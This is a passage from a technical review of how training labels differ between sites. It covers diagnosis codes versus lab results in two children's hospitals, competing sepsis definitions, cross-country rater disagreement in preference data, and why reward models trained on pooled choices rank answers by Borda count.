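| High potassium | 9.2% | 6.5% | 0.7 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 18.4 |
| Low blood sugar | 5.1% | 6.5% | 1.4 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 4.3 |
| Low sodium | 6.6% | 16.8% | 2.9 | 0.7% | 2.9% | 4.2 |
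| Low neutrophils (a white blood cell) | 7.2% | 7.3% | 1.0 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 2.2 |
| Anaemia | 25.0% | 42.6% | 2.4 | 1.6% | 17.2% | 9.7 |
| Low platelets | 18.0% | 15.6% | 0.8 | 0.3% | 8.7% | 14.8 |

Codes were more common at Stanford for all seven conditions, and the odds ratio was always further from 1 for codes than for abnormal results. This difference was largest for kidney injury, high potassium and low platelets. For low sodium, the test results differed nearly as much as the codes.

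The test for kidney injury was a high level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. SickKids had 616 admissions with severe results and Stanford had 612. But SickKids recorded 176 codes for kidney injury and Stanford recorded 1,139, so someone who had only the codes might think Stanford treats far more children with damaged kidneys. Even if every code at SickKids had gone to a severe case, the codes would have covered only 29% of those cases.

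If SickKids simply had a higher threshold, as in the two-hospital example, and coded only the very worst cases, its wards with more abnormal results should still have more codes. Stanford's wards did follow this pattern, with rank correlations between 0.51 and 0.87 for the seven conditions. (A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the wards in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.) At SickKids the correlations were only 0.01 to 0.36. Codes were so rare there that chance may partly explain the weak correlations, but they suggest that whether a sick child got a code depended heavily on the ward. A single hospital may therefore contain several sites, because its wards assign codes differently.

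Measured against the test results, the codes had an average sensitivity of 20% and specificity of 98%. The sensitivity figure probably makes the coding look worse than it was, because creatinine can be high from long-standing kidney disease, and a doctor may reasonably ignore a slightly low sodium level that soon corrects itself. But such cases occur at both hospitals, so they cannot easily explain a fifteenfold difference in odds between the two.

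Guo and colleagues suggest that coding practices may differ between Canada and the United States, and that the hospitals' record systems, or the conversion of their data for research, may have added to the gap. Three clinicians checked the choice of codes and the test results at Stanford, but access rules allowed only one to do so at SickKids. Some of the missing codes may therefore exist in the hospital's systems. A developer who drew labels from the same two databases would still get the mismatch.

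### When is a test result abnormal?

Labels based on test results vary less between hospitals, but they still vary. Each laboratory has a reference range, the span of values it treats as normal for a patient's age. SickKids took some of its ranges from a Canadian project on children's blood tests, and its ranges for potassium and platelets differed clearly from Stanford's.

High potassium was more common at SickKids than at Stanford when defined by each hospital's own range (9.2% of admissions against 6.5%, an odds ratio of 0.7 for Stanford relative to SickKids). Applying the same threshold for a mild case to both hospitals made it more common at Stanford (7.5% against 5.7%, an odds ratio of 1.3). Both comparisons used the same children and blood samples, so the change in cut-off alone reversed which hospital had the higher rate.

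Platelet counts show how such a reversal can happen. Stanford had 3,844 admissions with low platelets by both its own range and the common threshold, so the two cut-offs were probably identical. SickKids had 10,667 by its own range but 7,061 by the common threshold, so at least 3,606 admissions that SickKids would call abnormal would count as normal under the common threshold. This is the threshold form of annotation shift from the two-hospital example, and it happens here without anyone making a mistake.

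Reference ranges affect a model's inputs as well as its labels. Developers often convert test results to "low", "normal" or "high" before training, so the same platelet count can enter a model as "low" from one hospital and "normal" from another. Doctors may also treat a child differently when the laboratory flags a result, which changes the prescriptions and procedures in the record. Anyone with the original numbers can apply the same threshold to every hospital's results, but that doesn't help with children who were never tested.

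SickKids performed fewer of each of the seven tests per day in hospital than Stanford. An untested child can't have an abnormal result, so the label means "tested and found abnormal". Repeated testing also gives more chances to cross a threshold. If each test had an independent 5% chance of an abnormal result, five tests would find at least one in 23% of children. Results from the same child are not independent, so the real effect is smaller. Doctors also test the children they worry about, so hospitals with different testing habits may miss different kinds of patient. Some of the remaining difference between SickKids and Stanford may come from how they test, and some may reflect sicker patients, but it's impossible to separate the two from the test results alone.

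Even a precise numerical cut-off may mean different things in different hospitals. In *Prolonged Length of Stay After Lung Resection*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used "more than four days in hospital after surgery" as a label in both Shanghai and Seoul, but warned that it might not represent the same clinical state or discharge process in each.

### One sepsis model and three definitions

Sepsis has no single test, so hospitals and researchers identify it by different combinations of signs. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured how much the choice of definition matters. They kept the patients, inputs and predictions fixed and changed only the label. There was no such comparison for the recidivism models trained in Kentucky and Broward County.

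The model came from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems. The team trained it on about 250,000 encounters (hospital or emergency visits) in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts, using the Sepsis-3 definition. In 2024 the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, but doctors did not see the scores. The team then evaluated it on 198,494 encounters under three definitions of sepsis.

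Sepsis-3, the definition researchers use most, requires organ dysfunction and suspected infection, as indicated by cultures and antibiotics. SEP-1, the basis for reporting hospital quality in the United States, requires organ dysfunction and signs of inflammation. The Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), which the CDC designed to track sepsis in the population, requires organ dysfunction and sustained antibiotic treatment.

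| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Median time from arrival to onset | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

The model was trained on Sepsis-3. Its AUROC is highest for SEP-1, but its area under the precision-recall curve is highest for Sepsis-3. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is another name for sensitivity. Lowering the alarm threshold catches more cases but usually makes a larger share of the alarms false. The precision-recall curve shows this trade-off, and the area under it is roughly the average precision across all levels of sensitivity.

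The two measures disagree mainly because precision depends on how common the label is. If a share $\pi$ of patients have the label, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \pi)}.$$

Suppose an alarm has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% under every definition. At Sepsis-3's incidence of 2.9%, 19% of its alarms would be correct. At SEP-1's 1.2%, only 9% would be correct, because there would be fewer true alarms and about the same number of false ones. Specificity would have to rise to about 96% under SEP-1 to match the 19% under Sepsis-3. The AUROC does not depend on incidence, because it compares one case with one non-case.

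A model that guesses at random has an area under the precision-recall curve equal to the incidence, so dividing a model's area by the incidence roughly corrects for how common each label is. The model did about 8 times better than guessing for Sepsis-3, 13 times for SEP-1 and 6 times for ASE, which ranks the definitions in the same order as AUROC does. SEP-1's lower incidence therefore explains why its area is smaller than Sepsis-3's. ASE has the smallest area even though it is more common than SEP-1, because the model ranks patients less well under that definition.

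It is less clear why SEP-1 was easiest to predict. Its signs of inflammation include fever and a fast heartbeat, and the model's inputs include vital signs, so the label may be closer to what the model can observe. Timing may also contribute, because the evaluation used each patient's highest score before onset, and onset came latest under SEP-1, so the model had more data to use. The order of the AUROCs matches the order of the onset times, but three definitions are too few to prove that timing matters.

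The overall scores also depend on easy comparisons. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home, and very few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC fell to 0.75 for Sepsis-3, 0.84 for SEP-1 and 0.69 for ASE. The order stayed the same, but the gap between the best and worst definitions widened from 9 points to 15. (A point here is 0.01 of AUROC.)

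Differences of this size make published results hard to compare. Dutta and colleagues cite three evaluations of the previous version of Epic's model. The model's AUROC was 0.63 with a label based on SEP-1, 0.77 with Sepsis-3 and 0.83 with ICD codes. The patients differed too, so nobody can say how much of the 0.20 range comes from the labels.

Zhang, Kirchler and Wang (2026) combined 36 studies in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* and found a similar pattern. The average AUROC was 0.87 overall and 0.93 where ICD codes defined sepsis. The higher figure is poor evidence that codes make good labels, because codes tend to pick out sicker patients, as the German charts showed, and those patients are probably easier to recognise. Some of the studies also predicted death rather than the onset of sepsis.

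### When does sepsis begin?

Sepsis-3 does not give an onset time, so researchers who agree on the definition can still disagree about when sepsis starts. For a model meant to warn doctors hours in advance, the onset time is part of the label. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (Cohen, Foster and colleagues, 2024; a different team from the one that compared X-ray labels) tested three onset times already in use: when the patient's organs deteriorate, when doctors first suspect an infection, or whichever comes first.

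The team used intensive care records from a Boston hospital, where between 867 and 2,178 admissions counted as sepsis, depending on the definition. For each definition, the team trained a set of boosted decision trees, a neural network and a survival model (a statistical model of the time until an event). The last column of the table shows a later check on the second definition.

| Model | Organ deterioration | Suspected infection | Whichever is first | Suspected infection, stricter exclusions |
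|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 0.832 | 0.869 | 0.829 | 0.851 |
| Neural network | 0.805 | 0.856 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Survival model | 0.799 | 0.844 | 0.780 | 0.795 |

Changing the reading moved the AUROC by 0 to 6 points, while changing the model moved it by 1 to 5. The decision trees were best under every reading, but their score under "whichever is first" was lower than the survival model's score under "suspected infection". If two papers had each reported one of those two scores, a reader comparing them would probably have chosen the survival model, even though it was the weaker one.

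Much of this effect came from the choice of patients. The team excluded anyone whose sepsis began within four hours of entering intensive care. Suppose a patient's organs deteriorate after two hours and doctors suspect an infection after ten. The team would keep her if onset means suspected infection, but exclude her under the third reading, where onset means the earlier of the two events. The third reading therefore removes more people who are already visibly ill, and their sepsis may be the easiest to predict.

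To test this, Cohen and colleagues retrained the models for the other two readings after applying the strictest exclusions to everyone. The gap between "suspected infection" and "whichever is first" shrank from 6.3 points to 1.2 for the neural network, from 6.4 to 1.5 for the survival model, and from 4.0 to 2.2 for the decision trees. For two of the three models, more than three-quarters of the apparent effect of the onset time came from the exclusion rules. A researcher who changes a label's definition may unintentionally change the study population too, and comparing the final scores will mix the two effects unless the researcher keeps the patients the same.

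## Do human raters in different countries mean the same thing by a label?

Developers train chatbots partly on labels like "harmful", "offensive" or "better answer", which they get by asking people, often in different countries. They can't check these labels against a test, the way doctors can check a diagnosis code for kidney injury against a blood test. When raters disagree, they may understand the label differently, or they may understand it the same way and hold different views.

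### From choices to scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater typically sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer one answer:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}.$$

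If two answers have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers either one is 50%, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that if the penalty is weak, even a small gap in scores can greatly change what the chatbot writes.

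The formula doesn't include who made each choice. If 60% of choices favour answer $a$, the best-fitting lead is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The lead is the same whether every rater slightly prefers $a$ or 60% love it and 40% hate it. One comparison per rater can't distinguish these cases, but Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that two per rater can be enough under some conditions.

### Different readings or different values?

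Suppose raters in country A call 50% of a set of jokes offensive, and raters in country B call 75.8% of them offensive. People in B may use the word for mild rudeness, while people in A use it only for serious insults. Or people in both countries may use the word the same way, but people in B take more offence.

Let $C$ be how offensive a rater personally finds a joke. If raters in the two countries interpret the word differently, $P(Y \mid C, S)$ differs between the countries, which is annotation shift. If they hold different values, $P(C \mid S)$ differs and there is no annotation shift. The percentages are the same as in the two-hospital example, but here we can't use the inputs to tell the two explanations apart, because both countries rated the same jokes.

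This depends on letting $C$ be the rater's own judgement. A developer who believes that each joke has one correct label would count differences in values as labelling errors too. "Harmful" is harder to classify, because whether some medical advice would injure people is a question of fact, while whether a joke about religion does harm depends partly on values. The distinction matters because clearer instructions can correct a misreading, but may only make raters who disagree about values report somebody else's view.

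Raters who rank items in the same order but score them differently may be using the scale differently. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability, four raters had median harm scores ranging from 2 to 4 but ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. This looks like a difference in scale use, although a rater who is more upset by everything would also give higher scores. Raters also disagreed about individual cases, which the averages don't show. When they had to call a chatbot's response harmful or safe, they disagreed on 143 of 525 responses.

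Pairwise choices avoid part of this problem, since a rater who adds two points to every score still picks the same winner. But one rater may take "better" to mean more accurate and another, kinder. The choice also doesn't show whether both answers were harmful.

### Splitting disagreement into parts

For tasks without a single agreed truth, Chew and colleagues add personal truths to the item difficulty, annotator tendencies and momentary slips in their framework. Annotator $i$'s truth about item $j$ is

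$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij},$$

where $\mu_j$ is the view people share and $\delta_{ij}$ is the annotator's lasting departure from it. They also look for relational alignment, which means that some pairs of annotators accept each other's labels more often than their general strictness would predict.

They tested the framework on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and explained why. Two months later, the same four judged whether each label and explanation made sense, including their own, without knowing who had written them. Chew and colleagues modelled the chance that judge $k$ accepts labeller $i$'s answer to item $j$ as

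$$\log \frac{P(\text{accept})}{1 - P(\text{accept})} = \alpha + \text{labeller}_i + \text{judge}_k + \text{item}_j + \text{pair}_{ik}.$$

The estimated variance was 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for labellers. A typical judge accepted about 90% of answers. By these estimates, a judge one standard deviation stricter than average would accept 76%, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient than average would accept 97%.

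Chew and colleagues conclude that personal truths describe the task better than a single shared truth, but their evidence is mixed. By their own criterion, the variances for labellers and pairs should be much larger than the variance for items, but both were smaller. The estimate for judges comes from only four people. The evidence for momentary slips is weaker still, because nobody labelled the items twice. The team instead counted errors once from the label alone and once taking the explanation into account, and treated the two counts as repeated trials.

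Annotators disagreed most with the consensus on ambiguous items, yet they rejected their own answers less often on those items. This is a more convincing sign of personal truths, because the annotators seem to have had different interpretations and stood by them.

For raters in different countries, the main difficulty is that $\delta_{ij}$ covers how someone "interprets or evaluates" an item, so it combines how they read the item with what they value. Adding a term for country could show that raters in one place are stricter, but not why. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that even two raters who reliably agree may share a shortcut or have had the same training.

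### What counts as a bird

Differences in how raters understand a label are easiest to see where values hardly matter. Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, asked raters in the United States, Canada and India whether labels such as "bird" or "muffin" applied to images. Nineteen raters judged each of 10,668 image-label pairs, many of them chosen to be difficult.

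For one drawing of a bird, 67% of the American raters said yes, 60% of the Canadians said no, and all of the Indians were unsure. For another, 92% of the Americans said yes and 86% of the Indians were unsure. The raters probably differed over whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird, or over when to choose "unsure". It's hard to see what moral or political disagreement could explain these answers.

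Country had a much smaller effect than the wording of the task. In a second round, raters in the United States and India saw a computer's answer and said whether it was correct. The combined verdict changed for 35.8% of the 8,326 cases, but only 15 changed from a clear yes to a clear no or the reverse. Country by itself explained about 1% of the variation in ratings, compared with 8% for the type of task. The figure for country is probably too low, because the team first removed differences between individual raters, and each rater belonged to only one country. The Canadian results came from five people.

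### Datasets that compare countries

Earlier datasets on chatbots and offensive language have more to do with values, but their designs make it hard to tell whether raters differ in their values or in how they read the label. DICES, which Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023, has safety ratings from several people for each conversation. These ratings can show that people disagree, but not what they took "safe" to mean.

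D3CODE, a 2024 dataset, contains ratings of offensive language from people in 21 countries. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of such datasets, it also records six moral foundations for its raters. This separate measure of values makes D3CODE more useful than most. If raters in two countries had similar moral scores but still labelled the same sentence differently, it would be more likely that they understood the label differently. This evidence would be indirect, because raters may also interpret the moral questions differently, and six scores can't cover everything they value.

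PRISM, also from 2024, drew its 1,500 participants from 75 countries and recorded 27,172 comparisons between chatbot answers. Only one person judged the answers to each prompt, so people in different countries never compared the same answers, and any difference in their judgments could come from what they chose to ask. PRISM's data can help a model learn individual tastes, but it can't show whether people in different countries interpret a label differently or hold different values.

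In the largest recent study, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta (2025) surveyed 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose one of four answers. One was the default answer from the language model Llama 3.3, two expressed opposing values, and the fourth balanced those values. Most sets of answers contrasted traditional with secular values, or economic and physical security with self-expression. These two contrasts explain much of the variation between countries in the World Values Survey.

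Preferences varied widely within every country, but the two contrasts did not explain differences between countries. The team suggests this is because the prompts were about everyday matters rather than politics. However, the main analysis left out every case in which someone chose the default answer, which removed 61% of American choices and 35% of Indian ones, with the other countries in between.

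The gap between countries in default choices is large, and the survey can't explain it. Americans may have liked the values in the default answer, or the original English may have read more naturally than the translations. Careless answering could also have lowered the Indian figure, since someone choosing at random would pick the default 25% of the time.

Asking people to choose an answer removed differences in how they use rating scales, and labelling the answers by their values showed which values people favoured. But the survey didn't establish what people understood by a preferred response. In India, half of the participants chose to read in Hindi and half in English, so any difference between these groups could come from the language or from the kind of person who chose it. Randomly assigning bilingual participants to a language would have been a better test of wording.

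The team also released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and annotators explained 44% of their choices. One wrote that they preferred an answer for its "measured advice". Such explanations could reveal different ideas of what makes an answer good, but annotators were explaining their choices, not how they understood the task. Community Alignment is therefore better than PRISM for separating the two causes, but it doesn't do so by itself.

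Raters with different values may appear to agree if all four answers they are choosing between express the same values. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values. Asking the model to write four answers with diverse values, the method used for the Community Alignment dataset, raised this to 60%. Similar ratings from two countries in an older dataset may therefore mean only that the raters had little to choose between.

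*Disability Across Cultures* (2025) collected ratings and explanations from 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India, who scored online comments from 0 to 10 for toxicity and for ableism, or prejudice against disabled people. If one person wrote that ableism means only open insults and another included pity, they would be using different definitions. If both counted pity but only one objected to it, they would differ in values. Scores alone couldn't distinguish these cases. Separating them more reliably would require something like anchoring vignettes, which are fixed examples that everybody rates to show how they use a scale.

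### Borda count

Developers who don't know why raters disagree often train one reward model on all the choices anyway. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is not given to the reward model, such as the rater's country, values or reading of the instructions. They proved that a model trained without this context ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average share of the vote in head-to-head comparisons with the other answers.

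If the model predicts too few total wins for an answer, raising that answer's score improves the fit. Each answer's predicted and actual totals are therefore equal at the best fit. A higher score means more predicted wins against every opponent, so the answer with the most actual wins must have the highest score. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each answer any score.

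Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order x, y, z, and 40% rank them y, z, x. The table shows the share of raters who prefer the answer in each row to the answer in each column. The totals give the same order as the averages. The last column shows the scores a Bradley–Terry model would learn, with x set to 0.

| | Against x | Against y | Against z | Total | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
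| x | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 | 0 |
| y | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 | 0.31 |
| z | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 | −1.24 |

Raters prefer answer x to each of the other two by 60 to 40, but y gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to z. The learned scores imply that 58% of raters prefer y to x and 82% prefer y to z. The actual figures are 40% and 100%, so the two errors cancel out in y's total.

If the developer had never included z, x would have won, so the outcome depends on which answers the developer collects. Halpern and colleagues point out that chatbots often produce many near-copies of one answer, which can change the rewards of the other answers. Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60% falsely ranked y last, the totals would be 1.2 for x, 1.0 for z and 0.8 for y, and x would win.

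Choosing y may be reasonable, since no rater ranks it last, while 40% rank x last. But Borda count ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users mostly come from rich families and would rather not read about grants for poor students. A reward model would learn to leave this information out, even though it matters far more to the few who need it than it bothers the rest.

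Whether y is a good choice also depends on why the raters disagree. If the 40% hold different values, y is a reasonable compromise. But suppose everyone has the same values, the developer wanted the most informative answer, and the 40% thought "better" meant "safer". With clearer instructions, everyone would have ranked x first. The model learns to prefer y in both cases because the recorded choices are identical.

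Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a real mixture of this kind, an Anthropic dataset in which raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested them with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the harmless one for 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25% for the one trained on both.

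They then trained models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, the answers themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the mixture. A drop like this can be a sign that something is missing from the data, but it could arise either because raters read the label differently or because they hold different values. In another version, judging answers by the low end of their range reduced the preference for harmful answers to 13%, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary prompts.

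### Later replies

Real reward models can't fit each answer's score independently, because the same parameters produce all the scores. Ge and colleagues (2024) objected in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a linear reward model, which scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, can't carry out Borda count. Such a model may even give the lower score to an answer that every rater prefers, when that comparison has little effect on the overall fit and other comparisons shift the weights in another direction.

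More flexible models don't necessarily solve this problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that it can still occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with some small neural networks. They could rule it out for linear models under idealised conditions, where the comparisons evenly cover all directions of difference between answers. The Borda result is therefore best read as a tendency of reward models, not an exact prediction.

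Other replies concern majority rule. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that RLHF can fail to choose an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others, as with x here. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes a voting rule that would always choose x in this case. When no answer beats all the others, the rule would choose at random among several. Always choosing x would satisfy the majority but give the other 40% their least favourite answer every time.

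According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Xiao and colleagues proved in 2025 that RLHF follows majority preferences if a single person labels each comparison. Many datasets have one rater per comparison, but a model also learns from similar prompts on which other people chose differently, so it is unclear how far this result applies in practice.

Many developers also take a majority vote on each pair of answers before training and treat the minority's choices as noise. Halpern and colleagues explain that this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise votes they win. In the example, x wins two of these votes, y wins one and z wins none, so the reward model would now put x first.

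## What does a model learn when its training labels disagree?

A reward model trained on the choices of raters who disagree ranks answers by something close to Borda count. Most of the other models described so far learn from single cases, such as one patient's scan and diagnosis. For each kind of input, these models learn an average of the sites' labels, with more weight on the sites that supplied that kind of input more often.

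### The formula for pooled training

Suppose a developer pools cases from several sites and trains a model without telling it which site each case came from. Training usually minimises the log loss, a penalty of $-\ln p$ for each positive case and $-\ln(1-p)$ for each negative one, where $p$ is the model's probability of a positive label. Take all the training cases with the same input $x$, and let $q$ be the share of them with a positive label. Their average penalty is

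$$L(p) = -q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p).$$

The slope of this curve, $-q/p + (1-q)/(1-p)$, is zero only at $p = q$, so the best prediction is the share of positive labels. With unlimited data and enough flexibility, the model therefore converges to $P(Y=1 \mid x)$ in the pooled data. The law of total probability splits this by site:

$$P(Y \mid x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\, P(Y \mid x, s).$$

The factor $P(Y \mid x, s)$ is what a model trained only at site $s$ would learn. The factor $P(s \mid x)$ is the site's weight, the share of pooled cases with input $x$ that came from $s$. A site has more weight if it supplied more of the data, or if inputs like $x$ are more common there than elsewhere.

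At one extreme, nothing about the site can be inferred from the input. Each site's weight is its share of the data, and the model learns to average the sites' rules with the same weights for every input. At the other extreme, the site can always be inferred, perhaps because each hospital's scanner produces images that look different. One weight is 1 and the others are 0, so the model learns every site's rule and applies the right one at each. It has no rule for a new site, and will probably use the rule of whichever training site the new images resemble.

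The two-hospital example is at the first extreme, because A and B see identical patients. At a cut-off of 0.5, the model follows the rule of whichever hospital sent more records. Suppose 70% of the training data come from B. Patients with a severity of 0 or more get a score of 1, because both hospitals call them ill, and patients below −0.7 get a score of 0, because neither does. Patients between the thresholds get 0.7, the share of them who were at B. That is above the cut-off, so the model calls them all ill, as B does, and by A's labels it is wrong on 25.8% of A's patients. If 70% of the data had come from A, these patients would have scored 0.3, and the model would have followed A's rule and been wrong on 25.8% of B's patients.

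Common tests would miss this. The pooled model, like one that outputs severity itself, has an AUROC of 1 at both hospitals. Its average prediction of 68.1% matches the share of positive labels in the pooled data, although hospital A labels 50% of its patients ill and hospital B labels 75.8%. The model has measured severity perfectly, so a score of 0.7 reflects uncertainty only about which hospital the patient is in, but a doctor would probably read it as uncertainty about the patient's condition.

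### A limit on any single rule

More data from the same two hospitals would only make the estimate of 0.7 more precise. Let $f$ be any rule that calls a patient ill or well from $x$ alone, and let $y_A$ and $y_B$ be the labels that A and B would give that patient. If the two labels differ, $f$ can match only one of them. Writing $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for 1 when a statement is true and 0 when it is false, we have for every patient

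$$\mathbf{1}[f \neq y_A] + \mathbf{1}[f \neq y_B] \geq \mathbf{1}[y_A \neq y_B].$$

Because A and B see identical patients, averaging both sides over those patients gives

$$\text{error}_A(f) + \text{error}_B(f) \geq P(y_A \neq y_B) = 25.8\%.$$

A compromise threshold of −0.35 would be wrong on 13.7% of patients at A and 12.1% at B, which again adds up to 25.8%. A developer can choose how to divide the error between the hospitals but can't reduce the total.

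If the hospitals' inputs differ, the minimum total error is lower. For each input on which the labels disagree, $f$ must be wrong at one hospital, so the total error is at least the sum, over all such inputs, of the smaller of the input's frequencies at A and B. Anything in the input that helps identify the hospital reduces this sum. Suppose a small mark unrelated to illness appears on 90% of B's scans and 10% of A's. If 70% of the data comes from B, a marked scan comes from B with probability $0.63/(0.63+0.03)$, or about 0.95, and an unmarked one with probability $0.07/(0.07+0.27)$, or about 0.21. The last column of the table shows a third hospital with identical patients, A's definition of illness and B's equipment.

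| What the input reveals about the site | Score between the thresholds | Error at A | Error at B | Error at the third hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 25.8% | 0% | 25.8% |
| A mark that is right 90% of the time | 0.95 with the mark, 0.21 without | 2.6% | 2.6% | 23.2% |
| The site, always | 0 at A, 1 at B | 0% | 0% | 25.8% |

Site cues almost eliminate the error at the two training hospitals but barely reduce it at the third. The model in the last row would get a perfect score on held-out patients from A and B. If A switched to B's scanners, the share of its patients the model classifies as ill would jump from 50% to 75.8%, even though the patients had not changed.

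### What a model gains from being told the site

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) proved in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* that the best possible model without site information has an error rate at least as high as the best model with partial information, which in turn does no better than the best model given the exact site. The reduction in error rate from site information is at most the probability that the informed and uninformed models make different predictions. It is at least that probability with each disagreement weighted by the informed model's margin, which is the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely labels.

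In the two-hospital example, every margin is 1 because each hospital's labels follow a fixed rule. The two models differ only on A's patients between the thresholds, who make up 30% of 25.8%, or 7.7%, of the pooled data. Both limits therefore equal 7.7%, which is exactly the error the model would avoid if it were given each patient's hospital.

The gains varied widely across their three experiments. In the first, they trained a language model on 59,235 sentences whose sentiment 1,481 people had rated on a five-point scale. The model predicted 49.1% of individual ratings correctly from the sentence alone and 90.5% when it also had a profile of the rater, with details such as age and the region where they grew up. It seems unlikely that such details could explain so large a gain. A detailed profile may identify individual raters, and another method that used rater profiles reached only 54.2%.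 The second experiment was more realistic because it predicted the star ratings of reviewers who were not in the training data. Adding 20 other reviews by the same person raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4%. The third experiment was a control that used photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of things such as dogs and guitars, whose labels mean the same in every style. Naming the style improved the larger models by less than one percentage point.

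*Rethinking Generalization* (Nichyporuk, Cardinell and colleagues, 2022) contains the closest test of the pooled formula on medical labels. The team used brain scans from six multiple sclerosis trials, in which annotators had outlined each patient's lesions by correcting a computer program's output. Each trial used about 80 scanners, and the team reprocessed all the scans in the same way, which left the images from different trials nearly indistinguishable in brightness. They trained a separate model on each trial, one model on all six without the source (the trial each scan came from), and one on all six with it. The model with the source had a separate set of scaling numbers for each trial and shared everything else. The table gives Dice scores, which are F1 scores for the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) inside the outlines. The trials' names stand for relapsing-remitting (RRMS), secondary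 progressive (SPMS) and primary progressive (PPMS) disease.

| Trial | Trained on this trial only | All six, source hidden | All six, source given |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRMS-A | 0.784 | 0.766 | 0.787 |
| RRMS-B | 0.779 | 0.754 | 0.789 |
| SPMS-A | 0.782 | 0.756 | 0.788 |
| SPMS-B | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.737 |
| PPMS-A | 0.699 | 0.700 | 0.709 |
| PPMS-B | 0.742 | 0.738 | 0.744 |

Without the source, the model did worse than the single-trial models on five of the six trials, despite having six times as much data. With the source, it did slightly better than them on all six. The differences are small, but another comparison supports the idea that conflicting labels caused them. Based on the learned scaling numbers, RRMS-A, RRMS-B and SPMS-A formed one group and the remaining trials formed a second, with PPMS-B somewhat apart. The groups matched the version of the labelling software rather than the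 form of the disease. Extra data helped when the outlines followed the same style. A model trained on the first group alone, without the source, scored 0.792 to 0.794 on its three trials, better than any of the single-trial models.

In a second experiment, Nichyporuk and colleagues created the disagreement themselves by taking 500 patients from one trial and, for half of them, erasing every lesion of ten voxels or fewer from the labels. Nothing in an image showed which rule applied to it. One model, given the source of each image's labels, learned both rules. On the same test patients, its F1 score for finding small lesions was 0.784 when the model was set to the original rule and 0.496 when it was set to the rule that excluded them.

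The results for the model without the source departed from the formula's predictions. Small lesions should have received about half their usual score, and large ones should have been unaffected because they had the same labels in both halves of the data. The model found small lesions almost as well as one trained only on the original labels (0.790 against 0.795), but its overall Dice score fell from 0.844 to 0.797. The formula describes a perfect learner with unlimited data, and a real network trained on a few hundred patients may respond differently to contradictory labels.

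### The 2020 chest X-ray study

Cohen and colleagues ran an early and much larger test of whether a label name means the same thing in different collections. They trained models on four collections, from the NIH, Stanford (CheXpert), Boston (MIMIC-CXR) and a Spanish hospital (PadChest), and tested each model on the other collections using the labels that shared a name. They averaged three networks for each collection to reduce chance differences. They also rescaled each model's outputs to its best cut-off on each test set, so that a badly placed cut-off couldn't explain disagreements between models.

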